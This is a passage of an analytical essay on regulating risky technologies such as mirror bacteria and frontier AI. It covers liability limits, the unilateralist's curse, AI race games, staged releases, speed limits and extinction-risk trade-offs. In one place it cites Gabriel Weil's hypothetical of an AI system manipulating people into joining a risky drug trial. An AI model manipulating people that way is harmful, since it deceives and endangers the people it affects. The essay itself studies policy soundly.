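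Caution did little to slow biology because the moratorium lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. Biologists could also learn what they needed inside sealed rooms, using bacteria too weak to do much harm.

### Mirror life

All known organisms build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody can make one yet, but chemists can make mirror versions of some proteins and genes, and a few laboratories had hoped to build a whole mirror cell.

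In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, an article in *Science*, that nobody should build a mirror cell, and no funder should pay for one, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. One of them, Katarzyna Adamala, had worked towards building one. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, the scientists argued, and might hardly notice mirror bacteria. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror ones, and most predators couldn't digest them. If mirror bacteria could find enough to eat, they might spread through soil and water and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists thought a mirror cell was at least a decade away.

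This argument is weakest on food, since most nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for a mirror cell. According to the paper, some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and an engineer could give the cell the means to use ordinary sugar. Some antibiotics also have no handedness, so they should still work and might save an infected patient, but nobody could treat a forest with them.

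When scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss the warning, much of the debate was about how early to stop research. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could make drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China has made some of the largest mirror enzymes, argued in *Nature* that fear of an organism that is still far off should not stop research on mirror molecules, which can't reproduce.

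The two positions are partly compatible. Nearly all the foreseeable benefits come from mirror molecules, and chemists can make many of those without a living cell. A ban on mirror cells alone therefore gives up little, which is Gardiner's condition for deciding by the worst case. Whether to ban the mirror ribosome is a harder question, because a ban would give up real medicines to guard against a danger that needs several further steps. Waiting also works less well here than it did after Asilomar, when biologists could test weakened *E. coli* before they relaxed the rules. The most direct test of a mirror bacterium requires making one. Until someone does, biologists can only test its parts or study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules.

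### Can anyone tell in advance?

People often misjudged which losses were bounded. Biologists feared that recombinant DNA would cause an epidemic, but the danger turned out to be modest. James Lovelock measured a chlorofluorocarbon over the Atlantic in the early 1970s and wrote that such compounds posed "no conceivable hazard". A year after he published, Molina and Rowland explained how they could deplete the ozone layer.

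The biologists at Falmouth could set an upper limit on the possible loss because they knew what a gut bacterium needs to spread and could check that K-12 lacked it. Lovelock knew only that nobody had identified a route to harm. An upper limit covers only the routes that somebody has examined, so it is most useful when people understand a technology well and can test it in isolation.

A regulator in 1930 couldn't have examined the effect on ozone, but could have noticed that chlorofluorocarbons hardly react with anything. This was their selling point, and it meant that whatever leaked would stay in the air for decades. If a product persists, builds up and spreads everywhere, its makers should have to find out where it ends up before production grows very large. That rule would have cost little and left the safer refrigerators on sale. It would not have helped with asbestos, because officials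 failed to act even though it was known how asbestos caused harm.

No collection of cases can show how often technologies cause extinction, because only survivors can compile one. Suppose people had approved 200 technologies, each with the same independent risk of extinction, and survived them all. Even without this survivorship bias, their record would rule out only risks above about 1.5% per technology, at 95% confidence. A society that wants a 90% chance of surviving its next 100 technologies can accept a risk of at most about 0.1% each, as calculated earlier. Establishing a risk that low from the record alone would take about 3,000 approvals without an extinction.

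## Developers who do not bear the full loss, and releases that any one actor can make

A government can let companies release new technologies without reviewing them first, and make the companies pay for any harm afterwards. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has good reason to test its products, and people can use good ones without waiting for official approval.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that help decide between lawsuits after harm and regulation before it:

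- **Knowledge.** If the company knows more about the risk than officials do, it can choose precautions better than they can, which favours lawsuits.
- **Ability to pay.** If the harm could exceed what the company owns, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak, which favours regulation.
- **The chance of a lawsuit.** Victims may not know what hurt them, or may fall ill decades later. This also favours regulation.
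- **Running costs.** Courts deal only with products that may have done harm, while regulators must also review the safe ones. This favours lawsuits.

Lawsuits can make a company pay for only part of the harm it causes, even when the company is rich. In 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American claims over Vioxx. If the drug caused about 39,000 deaths, as the disputed estimate by David Graham and colleagues implies, the settlement comes to about $124,000 per death. US agencies now value preventing one death at more than $10 million. Asbestos victims often did worse. Johns-Manville, a large American asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and the trust that took over its debts has paid most victims a tenth or less of the value of their claims.

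It may be hard to tell which company's AI caused a harm. If criminals use several companies' chatbots to plan a fraud, the victims may never find out which one helped. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, would make developers pay for catastrophic harm even if nobody can prove negligence. That would make lawsuits easier to win, but a developer might still not have enough money to pay the damages.

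### A loss larger than the company

Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. A $50 million safety measure that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million but the company's expected loss by only $5 million, so the company has no financial reason to adopt it.

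If the possible harm were $10 trillion, the company would still expect to pay $10 million. Bankruptcy caps the company's loss even when nobody can set a limit on society's, so the threat of a lawsuit makes it no more careful about a harm that would ruin society than about one that would only bankrupt the company. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue, either. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, concludes that the most advanced AI urgently needs regulation before harm occurs.

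Limited assets also distort a company's decision to release a technology. Suppose the technology would bring society $10 billion if it is good and cost society $100 billion if it is harmful, and the company would keep a tenth of the benefit as profit. Society should approve the release only if the risk of harm is below 10/(10 + 100), or about 9%. The company would either gain $1 billion or lose its $1 billion in assets, so it would release the technology at any risk below 50%.

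Making the company pay for the whole loss, if that were possible, would cause the opposite mistake. With $1 billion to gain and $100 billion to lose, the company would refuse to release at any risk above 1%, although society should accept risks up to 9%. Capping its payment at $10 billion would correct the threshold, since 1/(1 + 10) is also about 9%. But the safety measure would then be worth only $50 million to the company, a tenth of its value to society. In this example, no single level of damages leads to both the right release decision and the right spending on safety.

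This is a reason to combine damages with safety rules. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) also favours using both, because regulators lack information and companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay.

Chen and Hua, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, separate ordinary accidents from extreme ones. For ordinary accidents, they find that making companies pay more than the actual harm can be good for society, because it discourages them from giving AI too much autonomy. But when companies can direct research at extreme risks, no liability rule leads to the best result, and regulation limiting those risks can work better. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion when a developer's payments can't exceed its sales revenue. They assume the regulator always wants what is best for society,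 but acknowledge that large companies can capture real regulators.

### Insurance, caps and near misses

A government could require the company to insure the whole $100 billion. A fair premium would be $1 billion, so the company would pay for the expected harm before the release. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company's safety work.

But insurers can also go bankrupt. Car insurers set premiums using records of millions of past accidents, most of which happened independently. Nobody has such records for an AI catastrophe, and one flaw in a popular model could harm many customers at once. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from their corporate policies. If nobody will sell this insurance, a law requiring it would amount to a ban.

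The United States faced this problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only a small part of the damage from a major accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the industry's liability and had the government cover part of it. Today, the owner of a large reactor must buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors pay up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion including the insurance. Congress would decide how to handle any further damage.

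This guarantees victims some money and gives owners a reason to care about safety at each other's plants. But $16 billion is less than a tenth of the €200 billion that an accident like Fukushima might cost. The cap is in effect a subsidy, because when a rare accident exceeds it, the industry doesn't pay the excess. The cap is easier to defend for reactors because the government also licenses each one. Capping AI developers' liability without a similar approval requirement would protect them from the largest losses while leaving them free to take the risks.

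Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed punitive damages for near misses. An article in Noema gives the example of an AI system that manipulates people into joining a risky drug trial. If the system does some harm but could easily have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, the company would pay for that risk as well as the actual harm.

Suppose one in 1,000 such accidents would turn into a $100 billion catastrophe. A court could add $100 million to the damages for each smaller accident, which a company worth $1 billion could pay. If the figure were one in 20, the court would have to add $5 billion, and the company couldn't pay. Punitive damages therefore work best when a danger produces many smaller accidents before a catastrophe. They do nothing about a catastrophe that comes without warning, and they give companies a strong reason to hide near misses.

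### The unilateralist's curse

Even a developer who would bear the full loss can release something harmful by mistake. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group whose members all want the best for everyone and can each act alone. Suppose five laboratories could each release the same harmful technology, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one releases it. With twenty laboratories, that chance rises to 88%.

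The most optimistic laboratory in effect decides for everyone, and it may be the most optimistic because it has made a mistake. To bring the overall risk back to 10%, each of the five laboratories would have to reduce its chance of error to about 2%.

They could decide together instead. Suppose each laboratory also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a good technology harmful. The results then depend on the voting rule:

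| Rule | Chance of releasing a harmful technology | Chance of blocking a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one laboratory can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three of five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one laboratory can veto | 0.001% | 41% |

A single veto has the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic laboratory decides for everyone. A majority vote makes both kinds of error much less common, but only if the laboratories err independently. If they all rely on the same faulty test, they will all be wrong 10% of the time under any of these rules.

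A laboratory can also learn from the others without a formal vote. Suppose it starts with even odds that the technology is good, and its own test then makes it 90% confident. If it learns that four equally reliable tests at other laboratories gave the opposite result, the chance that the technology is good falls to 1 in 730. But it needs to know why the others held back. If they did so only because they lacked money, their decision is not evidence of danger.

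Joint decisions make most sense for technologies that spread or that nobody can recall. If every country had to approve a drug before anyone could sell it, the slowest regulator would hold it up for patients everywhere. Separate decisions let countries learn from each other, as Americans could from foreign approvals of the cancer drug Eloxatin. A contagious organism is different, because one country's approval exposes everyone. An AI model is also different if its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because people can keep copies after the developer changes its mind.

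### When rivals race

The five laboratories all wanted the same thing. Rivals who want to be first may go ahead even if they agree about the danger. Suppose two companies or countries could build a powerful technology, and the first to succeed gains 10 if there is no catastrophe. If only one builds it, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that hurts both. If both build it, each has an even chance of being first, and the rush raises the chance of catastrophe to 12%. The table shows what one rival can expect, depending on how much a catastrophe would cost it:

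| Cost of catastrophe to each | Neither builds | Only this one builds | Only the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 4 | −5 | −1.6 |
| 100 | 0 | −1 | −10 | −7.6 |
| 300 | 0 | −21 | −30 | −31.6 |

If the loss from a catastrophe is 50, each rival does better by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and expect to lose 1.6, although they would lose nothing if neither built. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn that has a similar result. A firm may join a race it expects to be harmful, because a catastrophe would hurt it even if it stayed out. This may help explain why some heads of AI companies call for regulation of the technology they are building.

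At a cost of 100, each rival does best by doing what the other does, so both may hold back or both may build, depending on what they expect of each other. Babic and Wong (2026) compare competition over AI to this kind of game, which game theorists call a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. At a cost of 300, each rival should hold back even if the other builds.

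*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds the same three situations in a model of two states that could develop AI much more capable than people. The paper adds a fourth, in which the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe and the other races to overtake it. Racing is most likely when the two states are nearly level.

Restraint is also easier if coming second isn't so bad. In the middle row, if the loser of the race also gained 6 whenever there was no catastrophe, holding back would be better whatever the other did. Arbel and Tokson argue in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, that military competition over AI has no finish line and that a temporary lead brings little reward. If governments came to believe this, they would have less reason to race.

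Roussel and colleagues think a mutual pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see AI as dangerous. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a pause. Their evidence is mostly polls, expert statements and open letters, and it is hard to tell from these how governments would weigh a catastrophe against losing the race. More than 30,000 people signed the institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, but the leading companies did not pause.

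Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much racing could matter. The model measures danger by the cumulative hazard *H*, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A common rule for all the laboratories should add a month of delay if that would lower *H* by at least *r*, the monthly discount rate. A laboratory acting alone slows down only if the same delay by everyone would lower *H* by at least

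*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, this is about 8.3%, or 33 times the figure for a common rule. One reason is that a laboratory that slows down alone removes only its own part of the danger. The larger reason is that it also gives up some of its chance of winning.

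Gan starts by assuming that three laboratories race through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If each laboratory took full account of the danger from its own research, as perfect liability would require, the chance would fall to 33%. If being first brought no advantage, it would fall to 12%, and a common rule would lower it to 6% by stretching the 18 months to 69. In this model, perfect liability would achieve about three-fifths of the reduction that a common rule would, but would leave the chance of catastrophe more than five times as high.

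Safety requirements alone also have a limited effect. When the laboratories in Gan's model must spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they race faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. They would slow down if they all published every discovery immediately, because nobody could get ahead. But publishing would also give the discoveries to anyone willing to release something harmful, which could worsen the unilateralist's curse.

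The effect of one company slowing down by itself is less clear. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect its rivals to slow down too if its commitment is credible. Gan finds that rivals may only partly match the slowdown, or even speed up if the prize is small compared with what they already have. Competition can also cause too much delay. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may wait for a rival to test a risky technology first.

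### A gate in only one country

A country, like a company with limited assets, can bear only part of the loss it causes. Suppose a technology would bring a country a gain of 20 but has a 5% chance of causing a worldwide loss of 1,000, a tenth of which would fall on its own people. The expected loss is 50 for the world but only 5 for the country, so a government that considers only its own people's gains and losses would approve the technology.

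Even a government that counts losses to everyone may worry that strict approval rules will just move the work abroad. Suppose foreign developers are less careful, so that the same project has an 8% chance of causing the catastrophe there, compared with 5% at home. Refusal at home increases the total risk if it is more than 62.5% likely to make a foreign developer take over the project. But if the foreign developer would go ahead anyway, refusal leaves one project instead of two and lowers the combined risk from 12.6% to 8%. Someone who argues that "others will build it" therefore needs to explain whether the foreign project would replace the domestic one or add to it.

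According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Lian and Schaab's *Regulating AI in the Grip of International Competition* (2026) shows how strategic interaction between countries shapes their incentives to regulate. The problem is much smaller when the harm stays local. A country that refuses a dangerous drug protects most of its own patients even if every other country approves it.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two most capable AI models. According to an article in Lawfare, the company couldn't tell in real time which users were foreign, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone could download. The release shows how quickly customers can find a foreign alternative, but not that the order moved development abroad, because Z.ai must have trained its model before the order.

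A gate can also slow foreign developers if they depend on copying the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the country ahead. As the follower catches up, it has less to copy and its progress slows, so a leader that pauses stays ahead longer than the size of its lead suggests.

A mutual pause can hold only if each country can detect cheating in time to respond. Gan finds that cooperation is possible if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. Cooperation becomes harder as computing power grows, because a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner. The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to resume talks on AI, according to Caixin Global's *As AI risks rise, China and US search for different guardrails* (2026).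 Talks can help each side expect restraint from the other, which matters most in the stag hunt. If the rivals instead value winning so highly that each would build regardless of what the other did, they would also need a penalty large enough to deter cheating.

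## Trials, staged release and speed limits

An official who can keep a technology off the market can also limit how fast it spreads. That power matters most when nobody yet knows whether the technology is harmful. People may learn this by waiting, for example until researchers finish a long study, or only by use, as when a side effect shows up only in patients. Quasi-option value comes from learning by waiting. Where people can learn only by use, an official may do better to release a little of the technology and watch what happens.

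### A trial at one-tenth scale

In the earlier two-period example, the technology has a 30% chance of being bad, with a gain of 10 per period if it is good and a loss of 20 if it is bad. In this version, nobody learns which it is until someone has used it for a period. The official can run a trial on a tenth of the users, but any harm from the trial is irreversible and continues through the second period.

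| Decision | If good (70%) | If bad (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve fully and permanently | 20 | −40 | 2 |
| Wait one period, then approve | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Run the trial, then release fully only if good | 11 | −4 | 6.5 |

A good technology yields a gain of 1 during the trial and 10 after full release, while a bad one causes a loss of 2 in each period. The trial is worth nearly as much as waiting was when time alone revealed whether the technology was good, which was 7.

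If the harm is permanent, a trial on a share *s* of the users is worth 7 − 5*s*. Each extra participant has a negative expected value, so the smallest trial that gives a clear answer is best. If the official could end the harm after one period, the trial would be worth 7 + *s*, and it would be best to include everyone because each extra participant would have a positive expected value.

But small trials often miss problems. If the one-tenth trial exposes a bad technology with probability *q*, and the official releases the technology unless the trial exposes it, the plan is worth 1.1 + 5.4*q*. This is better than permanent approval only if *q* is above one-sixth.

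### When time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast an economy should adopt a technology if people learn about its dangers by waiting. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may be heading for a disaster, which would arrive at a random time and leave some of the sectors that had switched unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. A sector should switch once its extra output exceeds

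*µλη* × (the loss from being stuck with the new technology),

where *µ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance of being stuck. Since *µ* falls over time, the sectors where the technology could do least harm should switch first and the others should follow gradually.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the probability that the new technology can cause a disaster (*µ*) starts at 20%. If it can, a disaster arrives at a rate of 5% a year (*λ*), and each sector using the technology then has a one-half chance of being unable to switch back (*η*). The yearly harm in a stuck sector is between one and five times what the sector produces. After 20 years without a disaster, *µ* falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should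 take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. By their formula, about 29% of sectors should have switched after 30 years with the slower growth, but only about 14% with the faster growth.

The model implies, counterintuitively, that a better technology should spread more slowly. One reason is that the model assumes harm is proportional to productivity, so a faster-growing technology would also do more damage in a disaster. The other is that when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a delay of some years loses only a small part of them.

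Both reasons depend on debatable assumptions. When Acemoglu and Lensman keep the damage constant instead, in the paper's *Online Appendix*, adoption is much quicker, and faster growth speeds it up. They think proportional damage fits AI better, because a more capable system can do more harm when someone misuses it. That is plausible for cyberattacks, but less so for harms such as students learning less because software does their homework. The 60-year figure also relies on a discount rate of 4%, barely above the growth rate of 3.8%. This gives the distant future so much weight that people's gains from the technology in the next few decades hardly affect the answer.

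In this model, unregulated companies would adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax at the same rate in every sector can delay adoption but can't change the order, so they also consider a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors may use the technology freely while high-risk ones must wait until a set date. They find that a well-chosen sandbox is always better than having no rules, and that combining it with a tax is generally better than using either alone.

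### When only use reveals the danger

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans questions the assumption that people learn at the same rate however little they use a technology. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that adopts the technology. If a tenth of the economy adopts a harmful technology, there is a 10% chance that anyone notices the harm.

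Under this assumption, the one-tenth trial in the earlier example is worth 1.6, less than the 2 from permanent approval. The best trial covers about 58% of users and is worth 3.0. If the official can withdraw the technology, the best choice is to release it to everyone at once, which is worth 8.

Gans compares how much of a technology an official should allow in the first period with how much would be right if nobody could learn anything more about it. Here, an official is optimistic if they would approve the technology on the present evidence alone, and pessimistic if they would refuse it.

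| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By use | Faster | Slower for an optimistic official, sometimes faster for a pessimistic one |
| By waiting | No change | Slower for an optimistic official, no change for a pessimistic one |

Surprisingly, an official who is pessimistic about a technology should sometimes still release it. If the chance of harm is 45%, using the technology for one period has an expected value of 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 20 = −3.5. But using it for that period shows whether it is good, and if it is, a second period adds 10. The two periods together are worth 0.55 × 10 − 3.5 = 2, so an official who can withdraw the technology should release it. Even when adoption is permanent, a partial release can be worthwhile. At a 35% chance of harm, permanent approval for everyone is worth −1, but a first release to about 46% of users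 is worth about 1.

Gans is right that laboratory tests can miss how people behave once a product is widely used. But the model probably understates how much regulators can learn from small trials. A drug that injures one user in a hundred will almost certainly injure someone in a trial of a thousand people, however many people eventually take it. Gans's assumption fits harms that depend on how many people use a product, such as damage to public debate, better than it fits harms to individual users. Before an official approves a large release in order to learn from it, its supporters should explain why officials would learn much less from a smaller one.

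### When the developer and the regulator disagree

Developers are often more confident than regulators that their products are safe. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this undermines even a law that makes developers pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose a technology would earn its developer 10 if it is good and cost it 20 in damages if it is bad. The regulator thinks there is a 60% chance it is bad, and so expects a loss of 8. The developer thinks the chance is only 10%, expects to gain 7, and releases it. The problem remains even if the developer is rich enough to pay every claim.

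A tax based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm would avoid some of this, but it would not lead every developer to run a trial of the right size. In the model, a trial's results help decide whether to release the technology to everyone, and more optimistic developers expect to gain more from that release. A single tax rate therefore tends to leave the most optimistic developers testing on too many people and the least optimistic on too few. The regulator could adjust the tax for each developer if it knew each one's beliefs, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less tax.

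Guerreiro and colleagues propose two stages instead. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or only a test on a limited number of users. After everyone has seen the results, it approves the technology or orders its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what developers believe, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and so tests on as many people as the limit allows. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example.

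The number of testers depends on how quickly information arrives. In the model, the first testers provide the most information. With one choice of parameters, a quarter of the testers needed to guarantee an answer would give a 50% chance of one. The best test is larger when the regulator expects more from a successful release, and smaller when the test itself is likely to do harm.

This policy achieves the best outcome according to the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right instead, the limit delays a good product. Guerreiro and colleagues compare their limits with a tax that charges the same amount for each user. They acknowledge that a tax that took all of a developer's revenue for exceeding the limit would work just as well, so their result does not show that limits always beat taxes.

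Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, reaches a more favourable view of taxes and lawsuits in a model where companies and regulators share the same beliefs. The model has two competing technologies that researchers can improve. Suppose one of them has benefits of 10 and does harm of 15. It shouldn't be on sale yet, but it would be worth having if research raised its benefits to 20. A ban removes the incentive to do that research, while a charge equal to the harm preserves it. Gans therefore finds that taxes do at least as well as a ban on adoption, and that making companies pay after harm occurs often does better than restrictions imposed beforehand.

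That is a good argument against banning a technology whose harm is moderate and well understood. But Gans assumes that further research can make the benefits at least as large as the harm. If the possible loss is far larger than any likely benefit, or if the developer doesn't believe in the danger, a limited test is safer.

### False confidence and hard limits

A test that finds no harm makes everyone more confident that a technology is safe, but perhaps not confident enough to justify continuing. Suppose a developer is 60% sure that its technology is safe. It completes a stage of development in which a dangerous technology would give a warning half the time, and sees no warning. Its confidence rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75%. If the developer stands to gain 10 or lose 10, it will continue at any confidence above 50%. If society stands to gain 10 or lose 40, the developer should continue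 only above 80%, so at 75% it will continue when it should not.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, examine how to regulate a developer that is keener to continue than society is, when the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how quickly. They look for the rule with the best worst-case result. One such rule charges the developer a fixed fee to take part, charges nothing for each further step of research, and sets a hard limit on how far the developer may go. Below the limit, the developer can still stop if it gets bad news. Any news that makes it stop would also make society want to stop, because society is less keen to continue.

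The limit guards against the opposite case, in which the developer continues on weak evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a hard limit, in the worst case, warnings are just likely enough that their absence persuades the developer to continue. If the harm grows with each step, society's loss can then be unbounded. They think this pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, such as engineered pandemics, because the years before a disaster look much as they would if the technology were safe.

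When the regulator also learns as the technology develops, it should raise or lower the limit as its own beliefs change, but it shouldn't raise the limit just because the developer has become more confident. Officials need enough expertise to evaluate the evidence themselves, because without it they have no good basis for moving the limit.

### Speed limits

The 2024 model is mainly about learning by use. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* combines this with learning by waiting. The regulator sets the largest scale the technology may reach by each date and revises this schedule as evidence arrives. The one-tenth trial is a simple speed limit that lets the technology reach a tenth of its users in the first period, and all of them in the second if no harm has appeared.

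The first of the paper's two theorems is that the best speed limit gives society the best worst-case result of any rule in the model, including taxes on scale or speed. This holds whatever the developer privately learns and however much it favours risk. If the developer knows no more than the regulator, the regulator can do no better than choose the schedule itself. If the developer knows more and goes slower than the limit, it has either received bad news or decided to wait for more information. Society benefits from the slower pace because it has more to fear from a mistake than the developer does.

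A regulator might announce a rule today and have good reason to change it next year, and a developer who expects this may try to influence the change. The other theorem shows that when the technology can take only a finite number of scales, the speed limit is the only one of the rules with the same guarantee that the regulator would never want to replace partway through. The schedule may still change with new evidence, but only in ways the rule already provides for. This is useful because legislators can seldom bind their successors.

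The theorems assume that developers are always at least as willing to take risks as society is. A speed limit can't help if a company is too cautious, for example because it fears lawsuits over a vaccine that would save many lives. The theorems also don't determine how fast is too fast, so the regulator has to work that out from its own estimates of the benefits, the harms and what it will learn from each stage.

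### When slowing down adds danger

A slower schedule can also give people time to make a technology safer, but whether it reduces the total risk depends on where the danger comes from. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having an AI model in use, which builds up each month, from the danger of each advance to a stronger model. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so the danger from the advances stays the same while the danger from use increases.

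Suppose all the advances together carry a cumulative hazard of 0.2, and each month of use adds 0.01. Over 18 months the total is 0.38, or a 32% chance of catastrophe. Over 36 months it is 0.56, or 43%. Taking the extra 18 months lowers the risk only if safety research reduces the average hazard by at least about a third. If it halves the hazard, the chance of catastrophe over 36 months falls to 24%.

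Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. In a scenario based on forecasts by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies the path to advanced AI, Gan finds that safety research must be at least 57% as productive as assumed to keep both the monthly risk within about 1% and the delay within 12 months.

### Approving a treatment for some patients

The economist Charles Manski has proposed a form of staged approval for drugs. Regulators would let a company sell a limited quantity of a promising drug while longer trials continued, and would raise or lower the limit as results came in. Patients would get some good drugs sooner, and regulators could wait for evidence on survival instead of relying on early signs such as a shrinking tumour.

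Manski uses minimax regret to choose what share of patients should get a new drug. Suppose that giving it to every patient would bring either a gain of 10 or a loss of 20 compared with the existing treatment, and nobody can put a probability on either. Refusing the drug risks a regret of 10, and approving it for everyone risks a regret of 20. If a share *f* of patients get it, the regret is 10 × (1 − *f*) if the drug is good and 20 × *f* if it is bad. The maximum regret is lowest when these two are equal, at *f* = 1/3, where each is about 6.7. If later trials show that the worst possible loss is only 5, the share rises to two-thirds.

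An official who trusts a probability would rarely approve a technology for only some users once the trials are over. Guerreiro and colleagues' model includes that option at the second stage, but the best choice is always to approve for everyone or nobody. Each extra user adds the same expected benefit and harm, so if one more is worthwhile, all of them are. Manski's rule, which allows such a split, is for officials who lack a probability they trust and would accept a moderate mistake to avoid a large one.

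Partial approval also means that some patients get a drug that others with the same disease can't have. A lottery would at least give every patient an equal chance, and would let researchers compare the two groups fairly. If doctors chose the patients, they might pick the healthiest, which would make the drug look more effective than it is.

### Where staged release fails

Some harms appear only when many people use a product. If a drug kills one user in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 people has less than a 10% chance of recording at least one death, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 people. A larger trial can detect rare harms like this, but not a harm that arises only when nearly everyone uses the product. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for the possibility that only a release to the whole population would show a product's effects with certainty. For example, a staged release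 of a new social media algorithm may show its effect on the first users but not on an election.

*Technology Speed Limits* argues that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful systems have since been built without causing significant harm. That experience is only weak evidence about harms that would require more capable or more widely used systems.

Other harms appear too late for a trial to detect. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women the hormone drug DES to prevent miscarriage. Researchers did not link it to a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters until 1971. A trial that followed the mothers for a few years would have missed this. Gradual release can still limit the damage if the harm appears before everyone is exposed. Suppose a product reaches another tenth of the population each year and its harm becomes visible after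 five years. Officials can then stop the release with half the population exposed. If the harm takes twenty years to appear, everyone will already have been exposed.

A trial also fails if nobody can contain or recall the product. Suppose that in the earlier example a bad technology always escapes from the one-tenth trial and reaches everyone by the second period. The trial's value then falls from 6.5 to 1.1, below the value of permanent approval. A self-spreading organism or an AI model whose weights people can copy could escape this way. For such technologies, the official has to approve the containment before approving the trial.

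Trials are least useful when the trial itself could cause the catastrophe. Suppose a bad technology would cause a loss of 1,000 at any scale, while a good one would bring a gain of 11 with a trial and 20 with immediate full release. The trial has the same risk as full release but only about half the benefit, so full release is better. The official should approve the technology outright if the chance of catastrophe is below 20/1,020, or about 2%, and otherwise refuse even the trial. As with mirror life, any further evidence has to come from work that can't trigger the catastrophe.

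## How much extinction risk the benefits of AI could justify

A trial of advanced AI may itself risk causing the catastrophe. Its supporters expect it to speed up economic growth and cure most diseases, but many of them also think it could kill everyone. Several economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much of that risk the benefits would justify. Their answers range from about 0.001% to more than 90%, mostly because they make different assumptions about human welfare.

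### When to switch it off

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI system that raises consumption by a fraction *g* each year it runs, but has a probability δ of killing everyone that year. Society chooses only how long to run it. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount every year.

Let *u*(*c*) be the welfare from a year of life at consumption *c*, with death counting as zero. Running the system for another year adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) to the welfare of every later year, but brings a probability δ of losing *u*(*c*) in each of them. It is worth continuing as long as

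δ × *u*(*c*) < *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), or equivalently *u*(*c*)/(*c* × *u*′(*c*)) < *g*/δ.

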